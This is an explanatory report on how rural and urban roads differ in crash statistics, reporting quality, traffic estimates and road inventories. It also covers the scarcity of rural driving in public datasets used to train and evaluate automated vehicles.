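# Rural and urban road data gaps in the training and evaluation of automated driving

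## How do rural and urban roads differ, and which data describe them?

Developers train automated vehicles mostly on recordings of city streets, and the best evidence on how often the vehicles crash comes from services that operate in cities. In the United States, though, rural roads carry 31% of travel and account for 41% of traffic deaths. This mismatch affects both how well the vehicles drive on rural roads and how much is known about their performance there.

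An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a driverless taxi, does the whole driving task under stated conditions without a person supervising it. Driver assistance steers, brakes or accelerates while a person supervises and remains responsible. A crash rate for driver assistance therefore reflects both the software and the attentive human, and cannot be used as the crash rate of an ADS.

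Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer designed it to drive in. For example, an ODD might cover the streets of a single city at speeds up to 45 mph in any weather except heavy snow. A developer can leave rural roads out of the ODD until it has evidence about them.

Much automated driving software learns from examples. Developers record drives with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and people or programs label the vehicles, pedestrians and lane edges. The model then adjusts its internal values until its output matches the labels in these recordings, which are called the training set. Developers hold back other recordings, the test set, to measure how well the model does on material it has not seen. If both sets come from the same city, a high test score shows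 how well the model performs in that city. Domain shift is a difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which it later operates. It occurs, for example, when a model that learned to recognise pedestrians on lit pavements has to detect someone walking along an unlit verge.

To compare crash counts, safety researchers divide them by exposure, the amount of driving over which the crashes occurred, usually measured in vehicle miles travelled (VMT). Ten crashes in one million miles is a rate 100 times as high as ten crashes in 100 million miles.

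### How US agencies draw the line

To draw an urban area, the Census Bureau starts from a core of densely settled census blocks, the smallest units on its maps, and adds neighbouring blocks until the density falls below a threshold. The resulting areas often have long fingers that follow major highways and holes where there is a park or an industrial site, according to *Geography Definition*, guidance on safety targets from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA).

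The minimum size for a settlement to count as urban has changed several times. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *The 2020 Census and “Urban Areas”*, it was 8,000 people after the 1870 census, fell to 4,000, returned to 8,000, and then stood at 2,500 for more than a century from 1910. The Hawaii Department of Transportation's (2026) manual on boundary updates gives the current minimum as 5,000 people or 2,000 housing units. A town of 3,000 people with 1,200 homes could therefore be urban in the 2010 census and rural in the 2020 census even if its roads had not changed.

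Highway agencies use a modified version of this map. States may expand the Census boundary around urban areas of 5,000 people or more, but not shrink it, and FHWA approves the result. Everything outside the adjusted boundary is rural. States adjust it partly to take in industrial and commercial land where few people live, and partly to stop a main road from switching back and forth between rural and urban. Oregon advises planners to run the boundary through interchanges and major crossroads and to include airports close to the Census boundary.

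The national death counts use the adjusted line. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, records every crash on a public road in which someone dies within 30 days in its Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS). It classifies each death as rural or urban by the stretch of road where the crash happened. Police crash forms are a poorer guide. FHWA noted, in guidance that predates the 2020 census, that most states used other definitions on those forms, such as treating every crash inside a municipality as urban. Rural totals for the same crashes can therefore differ depending on which field an analyst uses.

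Even within FARS, the split between rural and urban deaths can change after publication. NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2025) reported 17,299 rural and 25,292 urban deaths for 2022, while the 2026 edition reported 17,375 and 25,216 for the same year. The national total did not change, but NHTSA had reclassified some crashes, which moved a net 76 deaths from urban to rural. This is less than half a percent of the rural count, too little to change that year's rural death rate at two decimal places. However, two tables in current use disagree, because *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, uses the older 2022 numbers.

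Between 2002 and 2005, rural travel fell by 8% and urban travel rose by 13%, according to mileage figures reproduced by IIHS. Drivers are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in three years. States redraw the boundaries between rural and urban areas after each census, so the most likely explanation is that many miles of unchanged road were reclassified as urban. If so, reclassification also accounts for part of the fall in the rural share of crash deaths, from 61% in 2000 to 41% in 2024.

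### One word for many kinds of road

"Rural" means only that a road is outside an urban boundary, so the term covers roads with little in common. An interstate across farmland is rural, and so are a two-lane highway, a gravel road to three houses and the main street of a village with 900 residents. Highway agencies use a separate system, functional classification, to sort roads by the purpose they serve. Arterials carry long-distance traffic, local roads give access to homes and land, and collectors link the two. The Hawaii Department of Transportation (2026), in its procedures for updating these classes, cites 2023 FHWA guidance that defines each class the same way in urban and rural areas and treats urban or rural as a separate context.

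Rural deaths in 2024 were spread across all of these classes. According to IIHS, 13% occurred on interstates and freeways, 44% on other arterials, 30% on collectors and 13% on local roads. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more accounted for 72% of rural deaths, compared with 28% of urban deaths. But 1,250 people died on rural roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where conditions may be more like those in a town than in open country. If an ADS developer reports "rural testing" after driving only on interstates, the testing covers the type of road where about one in eight rural deaths occur.

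Rural and urban road deaths also differ in kind. In NHTSA's 2024 data, 63% of rural deaths involved a vehicle crossing an edge line or centreline or leaving the road, compared with 36% of urban deaths. Among deaths after dark, 88% in rural areas happened where there was no street lighting, compared with 36% in urban areas. Only 16% of pedestrian deaths were rural. According to IIHS, intersections account for 17% of rural deaths and 34% of urban deaths. A city-based test programme that concentrates on junctions and pedestrians is therefore appropriate for urban roads but covers only a minority of rural deaths.

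Rural and urban deaths differ much less in how often alcohol or speeding is involved. About 30% of deaths in each setting involved a driver over the alcohol limit that NHTSA uses, and speeding was a factor in 28% of rural deaths and 29% of urban ones. But rural deaths of all kinds are more frequent per mile, including alcohol-related deaths, which occur at a rate of 0.47 per 100 million miles on rural roads and 0.31 on urban ones.

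### The 2024 death rates

NHTSA counted 39,254 traffic deaths in 2024, of which 16,006 (41%) were rural, 22,905 (58%) were urban, and 343 (1%) were unclassified. Rural areas had 1.56 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled, and urban areas had 1.01. The urban rate is consistent with NHTSA's mileage data, since 22,905 deaths over 2,269,186 million miles is 1.009 per 100 million.

NHTSA reports these travel and death figures alongside the share of Americans who live in rural areas, which is 21%. That share uses the Census Bureau's boundary between rural and urban areas, whereas the travel and death figures use the highway version. The contrast between 21% of people and 41% of deaths is real, but it mixes two slightly different definitions of rural. It also ignores how far and where people drive, so travel is a better denominator than population for a question about driving.

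The gap between the rural and urban rates narrowed from 2015 to 2024. In 2015 the rural rate was 1.92 and the urban rate 0.81, a ratio of about 2.4. By 2024 the rural rate had fallen and the urban rate had risen, bringing the ratio down to 1.5. The gap may have widened again in 2025. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) projects that rural deaths fell by 2% that year and urban deaths by 10%, which would raise the rural share of deaths to about 43%. These projections are based on incomplete files and divide the unclassified deaths between rural and urban, so they do not exactly match the 2024 counts above.

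Rural roads are 1.5 times as deadly as urban roads nationally, but the difference varies considerably by state, and the national ratio is a poor predictor of the risk on any one road. State rural fatality rates in 2024 ranged from 0.68 in Hawaii to 2.24 in Arkansas. The rural rate was 2.6 times the urban rate in North Carolina, but no higher than the urban rate in Hawaii, Maryland, Vermont and West Virginia.

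### Other countries draw other lines

The closest official comparison comes from Great Britain. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) classes a road as urban if it lies in an area of at least 10,000 people in England and Wales, or more than 3,000 in Scotland. Motorways are a separate category. The department publishes rates per billion miles, which the table converts to the US unit.

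| 2024 | Share of travel | Share of deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, rural | 31% | 41% | 1.56 |
| United States, urban | 69% | 58% | 1.01 |
| Great Britain, rural excluding motorways | 45% | 60% | 0.63 |
| Great Britain, urban excluding motorways | 35% | 35% | 0.47 |
| Great Britain, motorways | 21% | 6% | 0.13 |

Rural roads have more reported deaths per mile than urban roads in both the US and Britain, but much of the British difference depends on how motorways are classified. Counting all motorways as rural gives 1,047 deaths over 221 billion miles, or 0.47 per 100 million miles, the same as the urban rate. This somewhat overstates the effect of motorways on the rural rate, since some motorway miles run through cities. However, the US rural rate of 1.56 includes rural interstates, while the British rural rate of 0.63 excludes motorways,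 so the two rates cover different mixtures of road.

The difference between rural and urban roads in the British data also depends on the outcome counted. Casualties of all severities were more than twice as frequent per mile on urban roads as on rural ones (675 against 287 per billion miles), but deaths were more frequent on rural roads. Police records miss many minor injuries, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The reversal still matters for anyone predicting rural deaths from a large number of minor urban collisions.

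Road categories also differ elsewhere in Europe. Transport Scotland's *Casualties by type of road* classifies roads with speed limits above 40 mph as non-built-up; 92 of Scotland's 134 road deaths in 2025 occurred on these roads. For the European Union, the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* puts 53% of 2024 deaths on rural roads, 38% in urban areas and 8% on motorways. The Commission calls rural roads the most dangerous on this basis, but the percentages show only where most deaths occur. Comparing the risk per mile would also require the share of traffic on each type of road.

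### Share times rate

An overall crash rate is an average, and its value depends on the mix of driving behind it. Suppose an analyst divides all driving into strata, subsets such as "rural" and "urban" or, more finely, "unlit two-lane rural roads". Each stratum has a share of total miles and a crash rate of its own. Then

overall rate = sum over strata of (share of driving × rate in that stratum)

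This is an arithmetic identity. Multiplying a stratum's share (its miles divided by all miles) by its rate (its deaths divided by its miles) cancels the stratum's miles and leaves its deaths divided by all miles. Adding these results across strata gives total deaths divided by total miles.

For 2024, rural driving made up 1,024,845 million of 3,294,031 million miles, a share of 0.311, and urban driving made up the other 0.689. So:

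(0.311 × 1.56) + (0.689 × 1.01) = 0.485 + 0.696 = 1.18 deaths per 100 million VMT

NHTSA's published national rate is 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. It is higher than the combined rate for rural and urban roads because it includes 343 deaths not classified as either. Over 3,294,031 million miles, those deaths add 0.01 to the rate.

Urban data alone cannot establish that an ADS has a lower overall death rate than human drivers, because the overall rate in the identity also depends on the rural rate. Suppose an ADS has a death rate of 0.50 on urban roads, about half the human urban rate. If its rural rate equals the human rural rate of 1.56, its overall rate on the national mix of roads is 0.83, well below the human rate of 1.18. If its rural rate is 3.12, twice the human rate, its overall rate is 1.31, which is worse than that of human drivers even though its urban rate has not changed.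 The ADS matches the overall human rate when its rural rate is about 2.7. Urban driving data can show whether its rural rate is above or below that point only if urban performance is shown to predict rural performance.

### Two separate gaps

Two kinds of data are relevant, and both cover rural roads sparsely. One is crash records, which are reports of crashes from police, hospitals, insurers or companies. Together with traffic counts, they provide the shares and the human rates in the identity. FARS is nearly complete for deaths, but less serious rural crashes often go unreported and many small roads have no regular traffic counts. The human benchmark, the crash rate with which an ADS is compared, is therefore uncertain.

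Driving datasets are the camera, lidar, radar or trajectory recordings that developers use to train and test driving software. Few of these recordings come from rural roads. Software trained on so few rural examples may drive worse on those roads, and a test set that also lacks them may not reveal the weakness.

The gaps in training data and crash data have to be filled separately. Rural video can help a model learn where an unmarked road ends, which crash records cannot do, but it does not reduce the uncertainty in the human injury rate on gravel roads. Showing that an ADS is safer than people on rural roads requires injury rates for both the system and human drivers on the same kinds of road.

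## What is missing from rural crash, traffic and road records?

To calculate a human injury rate for gravel roads, an analyst needs a count of injury crashes, an estimate of the miles people drove, and a road database that shows which roads are gravel. Rural records are weak on each of these, and their errors carry over into any crash rate or prediction model that uses them.

### From the roadside to the database

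Police can record a crash only if they learn of it, and they may not learn of one that involves a single vehicle. A driver who runs off an unlit two-lane road at night, hits a tree and breaks a wrist has no other driver to exchange details with, and may simply call a relative for a lift. *Data Quality and Under-Reporting*, from the safety manual of the World Road Association (PIARC), lists lower reporting of single-vehicle crashes as a common research finding. *A comparison of hospital and police road injury data* found a police record for 79% of hospitalised motor vehicle drivers but for only 29% of hospitalised motorcyclists who had crashed alone.

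In British Columbia, police decide whether to attend a nonfatal collision, and their database excludes crashes on forest service roads, industrial roads and private driveways, according to Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues in *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries*. Forest service roads are overwhelmingly rural, so the exclusion rule affects more rural driving than urban driving.

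If an officer does attend, the report needs a location. A city officer can usually give a junction or a house number, while a rural officer may have only a distance from the last village. PIARC warns that every common method of recording the location can produce errors. An error of a few hundred metres can place a crash on the straight before a bend instead of on the bend itself, so an analyst who later looks up the road's features will get the wrong ones.

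Hospital records can add people the police missed, but they rarely show where the crash happened. British Columbia's hospital data contain no crash location. According to PHRN, an Australian network for linking health data, analysts in Queensland used to know roughly where patients missed by the police lived and which hospital treated them, but not where they had crashed. Ambulance records now supply some of those locations. Australia has no agreed national count of serious road injuries, and its national hospital figures lack detailed crash information, as the government research bureau BITRE notes.

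*Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* (Bhatti, Razzak and colleagues, 2011) describes the same problem on a 196 km highway between Karachi and Hala in Pakistan. Police recorded the kilometre point of each crash, while ambulance crews and hospitals recorded a nearby town or motel. Combining the three sources gave a much fuller count of casualties, but the researchers still could not identify the most dangerous stretches.

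Matching records across sources also introduces errors. A third of the Pakistani police records had no name, which made it hard to tell whether a casualty in the police records and a hospital patient were the same person. Police also misjudge severity. In British Columbia, a "major" injury requires an overnight hospital stay, yet about half of the drivers whom police put in that category had no matching hospital admission.

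### Are rural crashes reported less often?

US estimates of crash underreporting are national averages, and none of those cited here gives a separate correction for rural roads. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) collected details of 2,299 crashes and estimated that about 30% went unreported to police. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo, uses later NHTSA estimates that combine several sources: 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of nonfatal injury crashes are not reported to police. It also cites a study of cars fitted with recording equipment, which put the share for damage-only crashes at 84%, and assumes that police record every fatal crash.

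The most detailed comparison by area comes from British Columbia, where Branion-Calles and colleagues linked police, insurance and hospital records for 2015 to 2019. Of 4,850 drivers admitted to hospital, 24% appeared in neither the police nor the insurance data. The odds of being missing from both were 3.43 times as high for rural residents as for urban residents. Given the number of patients in each group, that ratio implies that roughly 44% of hospitalised rural drivers were missing, compared with 19% of urban drivers.

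After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and health region, the odds ratio fell to 1.36. The adjusted figure helps show whether rural residence itself predicts a missing record. But correcting a rural crash count requires the unadjusted gap, because the count must include missing records whether age, region or rural residence explains their absence.

Another comparison in the same study seems to show the opposite, with police recording 44.6% of serious driver injuries among rural residents and only 10.0% among urban residents. The results differ because this comparison covers every injury that the insurer classed as serious, even spinal injuries that an adjuster had first judged minor. Only 8.5% of these urban injuries led to a hospital admission, compared with 36.2% of the rural ones, so the urban total contains many more injuries of a kind that police seldom record. Both comparisons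 classify people by where they live, so a Vancouver resident who crashes on a mountain highway counts as urban.

In rich countries, police record road deaths much more completely than injuries. Danish police recorded 97% of road deaths but only 48% of injured car occupants and 10% of injured cyclists, according to an earlier comparison cited in *Understanding traffic crash under-reporting* (Janstrup, Kaplan and colleagues, 2016). In Pakistan, police missed many deaths too. They had recorded 22.6% of the deaths that Bhatti and colleagues identified on the Karachi–Hala road, while an earlier study put the figure for Karachi city at 56%. The road is a four-lane highway with at least 16,000 vehicles a day, so this comparison with the city may not apply to quiet country roads.

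Differences in who gets hurt can look like differences in police behaviour. In *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City*, police had recorded 61% of injured car occupants but 8% of injured cyclists. If those rates applied everywhere, police would record 56% of casualties in a rural area where 90% were car occupants and 10% were cyclists, but 35% in an urban area where half were car occupants and half were cyclists. Rural reporting would appear much better even though police recorded each type of casualty at the same rate in both places.

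Crash recording also varies by police force. Amoros, Martin and Laumon (2005), in *Road crash casualties in France*, found that police recorded 38% of nonfatal casualties in the Rhône area, and that the chance of a casualty being recorded varied with injury severity, road type, police force, and whether the crash happened in the rural or metropolitan part of the county. Because different forces police rural and urban areas, the effect of the force is hard to separate from the effect of the area. *An analysis of changes in mobility and safety of older drivers* reports Alsop and Langley's estimate that police in New Zealand recorded fewer than two-thirds of hospitalised vehicle occupants, with better coverage of multi-vehicle collisions and marked differences by region.

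Researchers can also estimate how many casualties appear on no list at all. The capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to count animals, relies on the overlap between two lists:

estimated total ≈ (police cases × hospital cases) ÷ cases on both lists

Janstrup and colleagues compared 12,637 police cases with 18,896 hospital cases in the Danish province of Funen and found 4,334 on both lists. The hospital list therefore contained 34% of the police cases. If it also contained 34% of all cases, the total would be about 55,000, or about twice the 27,199 people on either list.

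This calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make a person more likely to appear on the other. That assumption probably fails on fast multi-lane roads, because a serious crash there brings both police and ambulances. Janstrup and colleagues found that police-recorded injuries were more likely to appear in hospital data where speed limits were higher. This extra overlap makes the estimated total too low. The estimate could also be too high for a different reason. Watson (2014), in *Piecing the puzzle together*, linked Queensland's records and warned that the usual way of selecting crash cases from health data may include people who were not in road crashes, which would exaggerate police underreporting.

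The evidence is therefore strongest for serious nonfatal injuries, which were missing more often for rural residents of British Columbia. None of these studies settles whether reporting of minor crashes is worse on rural roads.

### Estimating traffic on quiet roads

The US Department of Transportation's *ITS for Rural Areas* reports that rural areas contain 68% of US lane-miles but carry only 31% of travel. The average rural lane therefore carries about a fifth as much traffic as the average urban one, although the two percentages use slightly different definitions of rural. Counting vehicles on every quiet road would be expensive and would cover very little traffic. The report also cites a 2023 survey in which local agencies in large metropolitan areas were significantly more likely than those in smaller urban and rural areas to use roadside detectors such as radar and wire loops in the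 road surface.

Highway agencies fill gaps in traffic counts by extrapolation. Permanent counters run all year at a limited number of sites. Elsewhere, a crew sets out a portable counter for a day or two, and an analyst scales the count using seasonal and weekday patterns from permanent counters on similar roads. This gives an estimate of annual average daily traffic (AADT), the number of vehicles that pass on an average day. Multiplying AADT by the road's length in miles and by 365 gives yearly vehicle miles traveled (VMT). A two-mile road with an AADT of 150 has 109,500 VMT a year.

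If a local road has no traffic count, agencies may use a typical value for roads of that class or predict traffic from nearby homes and jobs. If the typical value is 150 vehicles a day but the road carries 75, its estimated VMT is twice the true figure. Estimates from short counts can also be wrong, for example when a crew counts traffic on a farm road during harvest and the analyst adjusts the result with the seasonal pattern of a commuter highway. Some of these errors average out across a whole state, but they matter more on a single road or in a small stratum, such as unpaved roads with fewer than 200 vehicles a day.

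Scanlon and colleagues report that Arizona and California compile vehicle miles traveled each year and submit the figures to the Federal Highway Administration. A systematic error in a state's method can therefore pass into the national totals.

### When both the crashes and the miles are wrong

A crash rate combines the error in the crash count with the error in the VMT:

recorded rate = true rate × (share of crashes recorded ÷ (estimated VMT ÷ true VMT))

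Suppose a group of rural roads has 100 injury crashes over 50 million miles driven, a true rate of 200 per 100 million miles. Police record 68 of them, which matches the national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The recorded rate then depends on the estimate of miles driven.

| Estimated VMT | Error in VMT | Recorded rate per 100 million | Error in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 32% too low | 200 | none |
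| 40 million | 20% too low | 170 | 15% too low |
| 50 million | none | 136 | 32% too low |
| 62.5 million | 25% too high | 109 | 46% too low |

The errors cancel completely only when the agency underestimates travel by the same proportion as the police undercount crashes. They compound when the police miss crashes and the agency overestimates travel. If the human crash rate is 46% too low, an ADS whose operator logs every crash and mile would look worse against human drivers than it is.

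Nearly all fatal crashes are counted, so there is almost no undercount to offset an error in vehicle miles traveled (VMT). Underestimating VMT by 20% therefore makes the death rate 25% too high. An error of the same proportion in rural and urban VMT would leave the ratio of their death rates unchanged, but the British Columbia results give some reason to doubt that the proportions are the same.

Collecting more years of data reduces random error but doesn't correct for underreporting. A count of 68 crashes has a random error of about 12% (one divided by the square root of 68), and counting four times as many crashes would halve that error. But if police miss a third of crashes every year, the average over ten years is still a third too low.

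The crash count and the VMT may also cover different roads, for instance when an analyst takes rural crashes from police forms and rural miles from FHWA. Scanlon and colleagues list such mismatches among the main problems in building a benchmark.

### What road inventories leave out

A road inventory is a database that lists the features of each stretch of road, such as its surface, lane and shoulder width, curves and markings. Without one, an analyst cannot calculate a crash rate for a particular kind of road. Police might record 40 crashes on sharp unmarked bends, but to calculate a rate, the analyst also needs to know where all such bends are, including those without crashes, and how much traffic uses them.

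Some road features need more frequent surveys than others. A curve's radius can stay the same for decades, while paint wears away, gravel shifts and vegetation grows over signs. An inventory may therefore be right about a road's shape but wrong about the markings a camera would see today.

Steve Birdsall, chief executive of the road survey company Gaist, writes that about 15% of markings on Britain's main A roads are in poor condition, as are nearly half of those on minor C roads. His figures come from *Lining the Way*, a report Gaist produced for the Department for Transport in 2021. He says conditions have since got worse but gives no newer figure. Gaist sells the kind of survey he recommends, so an independent check would be valuable. Even if the percentages are right, they cover only existing markings and do not show how many miles of road have none, which is a separate problem for a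 system that follows painted lines.

Birdsall also writes that Britain has no unified national view of road condition, because local authorities hold the data separately and often inspect roads only in response to problems. Northern Ireland is becoming an exception, as a survey of its full network is under way.

### Animal collisions

Animals are a hazard on rural roads, and records of collisions with them are especially selective. Auto Express' *Dangers of driving in the dark confirmed* reports that 79% of animal-related injury collisions in Great Britain from 2021 to 2025 happened on country roads and 54% in darkness. The figures come from an analysis of Department for Transport data by Volvo, which sells cars with a system for detecting large animals. Over the five years, more than 1,500 animal-related collisions injured or killed 1,939 people.

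Rural roads other than motorways carried 45% of British traffic in 2024. If "country roads" in the collision figures means these same roads, they had about 4.6 times as many animal-related injury collisions per vehicle mile as all other roads combined.

These are police records of collisions in which a person was hurt. They omit unreported injuries and collisions that killed an animal and damaged a car but injured no one. The British Deer Society estimates that vehicles injure or kill more than 40,000 deer a year in the UK, over 100 for every animal-related injury collision in the police data. Some crashes may also be recorded under another cause, because if a driver swerves around a deer and hits a tree, the animal will probably be gone before an officer arrives.

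A developer also needs to know how often animals step into the road without being hit, which collision records can't show. Roadside sensors could measure this. The US Department of Transportation describes a radar system in Idaho that detects animals on a rural two-lane road and warns drivers. The system costs about $60,000 per 250 metres, so a state could afford to monitor known crossing points but not its whole rural network.

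### Models that learn from these records

Highway agencies and researchers use crash records to build three main kinds of model. Crash-frequency models predict how many crashes a stretch of road will have. Crash-severity models predict how badly people will be hurt in a crash. Risk maps combine such predictions, or plain crash counts, to rank places by danger. These models range from simple regressions to neural networks, but all learn from recorded crashes.

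Differences in how crashes are reported can distort a model's estimates of danger. Scanlon and colleagues note that some California police agencies send the state reports of only some of their damage-only crashes, and others send none. A risk map that counted all recorded crashes would make those areas look safer than they are. Severity models, by contrast, overstate danger because minor injuries are the most likely to go unrecorded. On the Karachi–Hala road, there were 19 deaths for every 100 casualties in police records, but only 9 or 10 in hospital and ambulance records. A severity model trained on the police data would put the risk of death at about double the level in the other two sources.

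Applying a model trained on urban roads to rural ones adds further errors. In Britain, about 0.7% of reported casualties on urban roads die, compared with 2.2% on rural roads, excluding motorways. A severity model that learned only the urban average would predict about a third of rural deaths. Adding speed limit, lighting and crash type as inputs should reduce this error, but only if the urban data contain enough fast, unlit roads for the model to learn how those conditions affect severity.

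Frequency models can fail less visibly. They usually assume that crashes rise with some power of traffic. Suppose crashes are proportional to AADT in one model and to AADT to the power 0.8 in another, and both predict the same number at 20,000 vehicles a day. Between 15,000 and 25,000 vehicles a day, their predictions differ by no more than 6%, so it would be hard to tell which is right using data from city arterials. At 300 vehicles a day, the second model predicts 2.3 times as many crashes as the first.

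Engineers often adjust a borrowed model with a calibration factor, which is the number of crashes observed in the new area divided by the number the model predicted. This corrects the overall total but not the relation between traffic and crashes, so the model may still rank quiet roads wrongly against busier ones. Calculating the factor also requires a reliable rural crash count.

### Sparse counts and empirical Bayes

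Even with perfect reporting, most short stretches of quiet road would have very few crashes. A one-mile road with 300 vehicles a day carries about 550,000 vehicle miles in five years. At 100 injury crashes per 100 million vehicle miles, the expected number of crashes is 0.55, and the chance of having none is 58%. If the road were twice as dangerous, the chance of having none would still be 33%. For a one-mile city arterial with 20,000 vehicles a day and the original rate of 100 per 100 million, the expected number would be about 37.

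An agency that ranks roads by their crash counts will therefore select busy roads with long crash histories. Machine-learning models tend to select the same roads, since most of the crashes they learn from happened there and predicting zero for every quiet road is usually close to correct. Ranking by crash rate creates a different problem, because a single crash gives the quiet road in this example a recorded rate of 183 per 100 million miles, nearly double its true rate, and no crashes gives it a rate of zero.

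Empirical Bayes estimation deals with this by combining each road's own crash count with the number a model predicts for similar roads:

estimate = w × predicted crashes + (1 − w) × observed crashes

w = 1 ÷ (1 + k × predicted crashes)

Here k measures how much the true averages of similar roads differ. The weight follows from Bayes' rule if those averages have a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive quantities) with a variance of k times the squared mean, and if the crash count on each road varies randomly around that road's average.

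Suppose k is 0.5. The quiet road has 0.55 predicted crashes, so w is 0.78. If two crashes occur, the estimate is 0.86. If none occur, it is 0.43, so the estimated risk stays above zero even without a recorded crash. For the city arterial, w is only 0.05, and 50 observed crashes give an estimate of 49. The method relies more on similar roads when a road has little crash history of its own.

For quiet rural roads, most of the estimate therefore comes from the prediction. If the prediction is based on urban roads or a poor guess at AADT, empirical Bayes will largely reproduce the error. In a model where crashes are proportional to traffic, doubling the AADT raises the estimate for the crash-free road from 0.43 to 0.71. The method also can't correct for unreported crashes, because both the observed count and the model use only recorded crashes.

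Another approach scores roads by physical features, such as sharp curves, narrow shoulders and trees close to the edge, rather than by their crash history. The score can flag a dangerous bend before anyone has crashed there. However, the weight for each feature still has to come from research on crashes elsewhere, and the score can use only features recorded in a road inventory.

3BL Media's *Redefining Rural Road Safety*, a 2026 press release about a joint proposal from the transport charity The Ray and the software company Abley, claims that targeting 6% of high-risk rural networks can prevent up to 20% of severe incidents. The release names no study, location or period for the figure. If the 6% is a share of road length, preventing 20% of severe incidents would require those roads to account for at least 20% of the total, even if treatment prevented every severe incident on them. If treatment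 prevented half, they would need to account for 40%. Crashes may well be that concentrated on some networks, but an agency would need crash and traffic data from its own roads to find out.

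## How much rural driving do driving datasets contain?

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) examined 78 public datasets of road images and video and found only five (6%) whose creators explicitly report recording in rural areas. This is the most direct evidence, but it doesn't measure how much rural driving each dataset contains, so the rural share of the recordings could be much larger or smaller than 6%.

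A dataset may include rural roads even if its description doesn't mention them. A team driving between two towns may film ten minutes of open country and still describe the result as "urban and highway". Huang and colleagues found no city-level information for 33 of the 78 datasets, so readers cannot use place names to guess what kinds of road those datasets cover. Thirteen of the datasets consist of crash footage from the web, and some of those crashes probably happened on country roads.

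The count of five may also overstate how much rural driving is available, because a dataset can qualify with a single rural drive. Three of the datasets that Huang and colleagues describe as covering rural areas are collections of traffic signs: DFG from Slovenia, GTSDB from the area around Bochum in Germany, and CTSU from China. Each CTSU image shows only a single sign. If these three are among the five, only two of the 78 datasets are known to show rural roads for any purpose other than collecting traffic signs.

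The 6% figure also depends on which datasets the survey included. The survey's title refers to urban street scenes, although its stated selection rules do not exclude rural datasets. It also includes 12 datasets on road damage, most of them close-up pictures of cracks and potholes. The figure therefore describes public image collections related to road safety, not everything developers use to train an ADS.

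Other researchers describe the same pattern in general terms. Carney, Johnson-Kaiser and Ahmad (2023) write that most testing and development takes place in cities and suburbs. Silva and Calabrese, who study collisions with wildlife, say that research focuses almost exclusively on urban scenarios and pedestrians, and that little of it transfers to animals. Dagens PS's *Självkörande bilar på landet?*, a Swedish news article from October 2026, mentions a Springer Nature paper on how development and testing use city driving almost exclusively. The article relies on another publication's summary and does not give the paper's title or authors, so readers cannot check the claim from it.

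### Widely used datasets compared

The table compares commonly used datasets with some that include rural or unstructured roads. The newest is *URScenes*, which its creators presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026. The details for nuScenes, Argoverse 2, PREVENTION, GTSDB and DFG come from Huang and colleagues, and those for KITTI, Cityscapes, BDD100K and Waymo Open come from their creators' descriptions. For datasets made up of short clips, the hours are the number of clips multiplied by their length.

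| Dataset | Location | Size | Road types | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany, and surroundings | About 6 hours | City, rural, motorway | Boxes around road users |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | 25,000 labelled images | City streets | Class of each pixel |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and other US areas | 100,000 clips of about 40 s (1,100 hours) | City, residential, highway | Boxes, lane markings, drivable area |
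| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 1,000 clips of 20 s (5.6 hours) | Urban | 3D boxes in 23 classes, road map |
| Waymo Open, sensor data | San Francisco, Mountain View and Phoenix | 1,150 clips of 20 s (6.4 hours) | Urban and suburban | 2D and 3D boxes |
| Argoverse 2, sensor data | Six US cities | 1,000 clips of 15 s (4.2 hours) | Urban | 3D boxes, lane and crosswalk map |
| PREVENTION | Three areas of Madrid | 5.9 hours, 540 km | Mainly highway, some urban | Vehicle paths, lane changes |
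| GTSDB, extended version | Around Bochum, Germany | 900 images | Urban, rural, highway | Signs in 164 classes |
| DFG | Slovenia | 6,957 images | Urban and rural | Signs in 200 classes |
| URScenes | Not given in its abstract | 472 clips of 30 s (3.9 hours) | Unstructured | 3D boxes, object tracks, occupied space |

KITTI, one of the oldest datasets in the table, covers the city of Karlsruhe and rural roads around it. But the whole collection lasts only about six hours, so even if a large share of it is rural, that would amount to an hour or two of driving in one part of Germany.

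BDD100K may contain rural driving that is hard to find, because its scene labels include city streets, residential areas and highways but no rural category. A two-lane country road has to go under another label. If 1% of the clips came from rural roads, they would total about 11 hours, nearly twice the length of KITTI.

A dataset can cover many countries without covering rural roads. The broadest datasets in the survey by Huang and colleagues span 12 European countries. A team that recorded only in the centre of one large city in each of 12 countries would capture a wide variety of signs, trams and buildings, but no farm tracks.

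Some datasets also record certain weather or light conditions on only one type of road. In *RADIATE* (2020), a collection of radar recordings made partly in and around Edinburgh, the night recordings come from a motorway, and the rain, fog and snow recordings all come from suburbs. None of its seven scenarios is rural. If a model does badly on the snow recordings, a researcher cannot separate the effect of snow from the effect of suburban streets, let alone predict how the model would do on a snow-covered country road.

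### URScenes and unstructured roads

"Unstructured" is the closest common label to "rural" in recent dataset papers. It usually refers to places without the regular lane lines, signals and signs that many automated systems rely on. *Autonomous Driving in Unstructured Environments* (2024) classifies both urban areas and highways as structured, which would include a rural interstate.

URScenes has 472 scenes, more than 28,000 labelled samples and 119,000 sensor sweeps. It has about two labelled samples per second, the same rate as nuScenes. It is about 70% as large as nuScenes by both hours and labelled samples, which is substantial for a public dataset.

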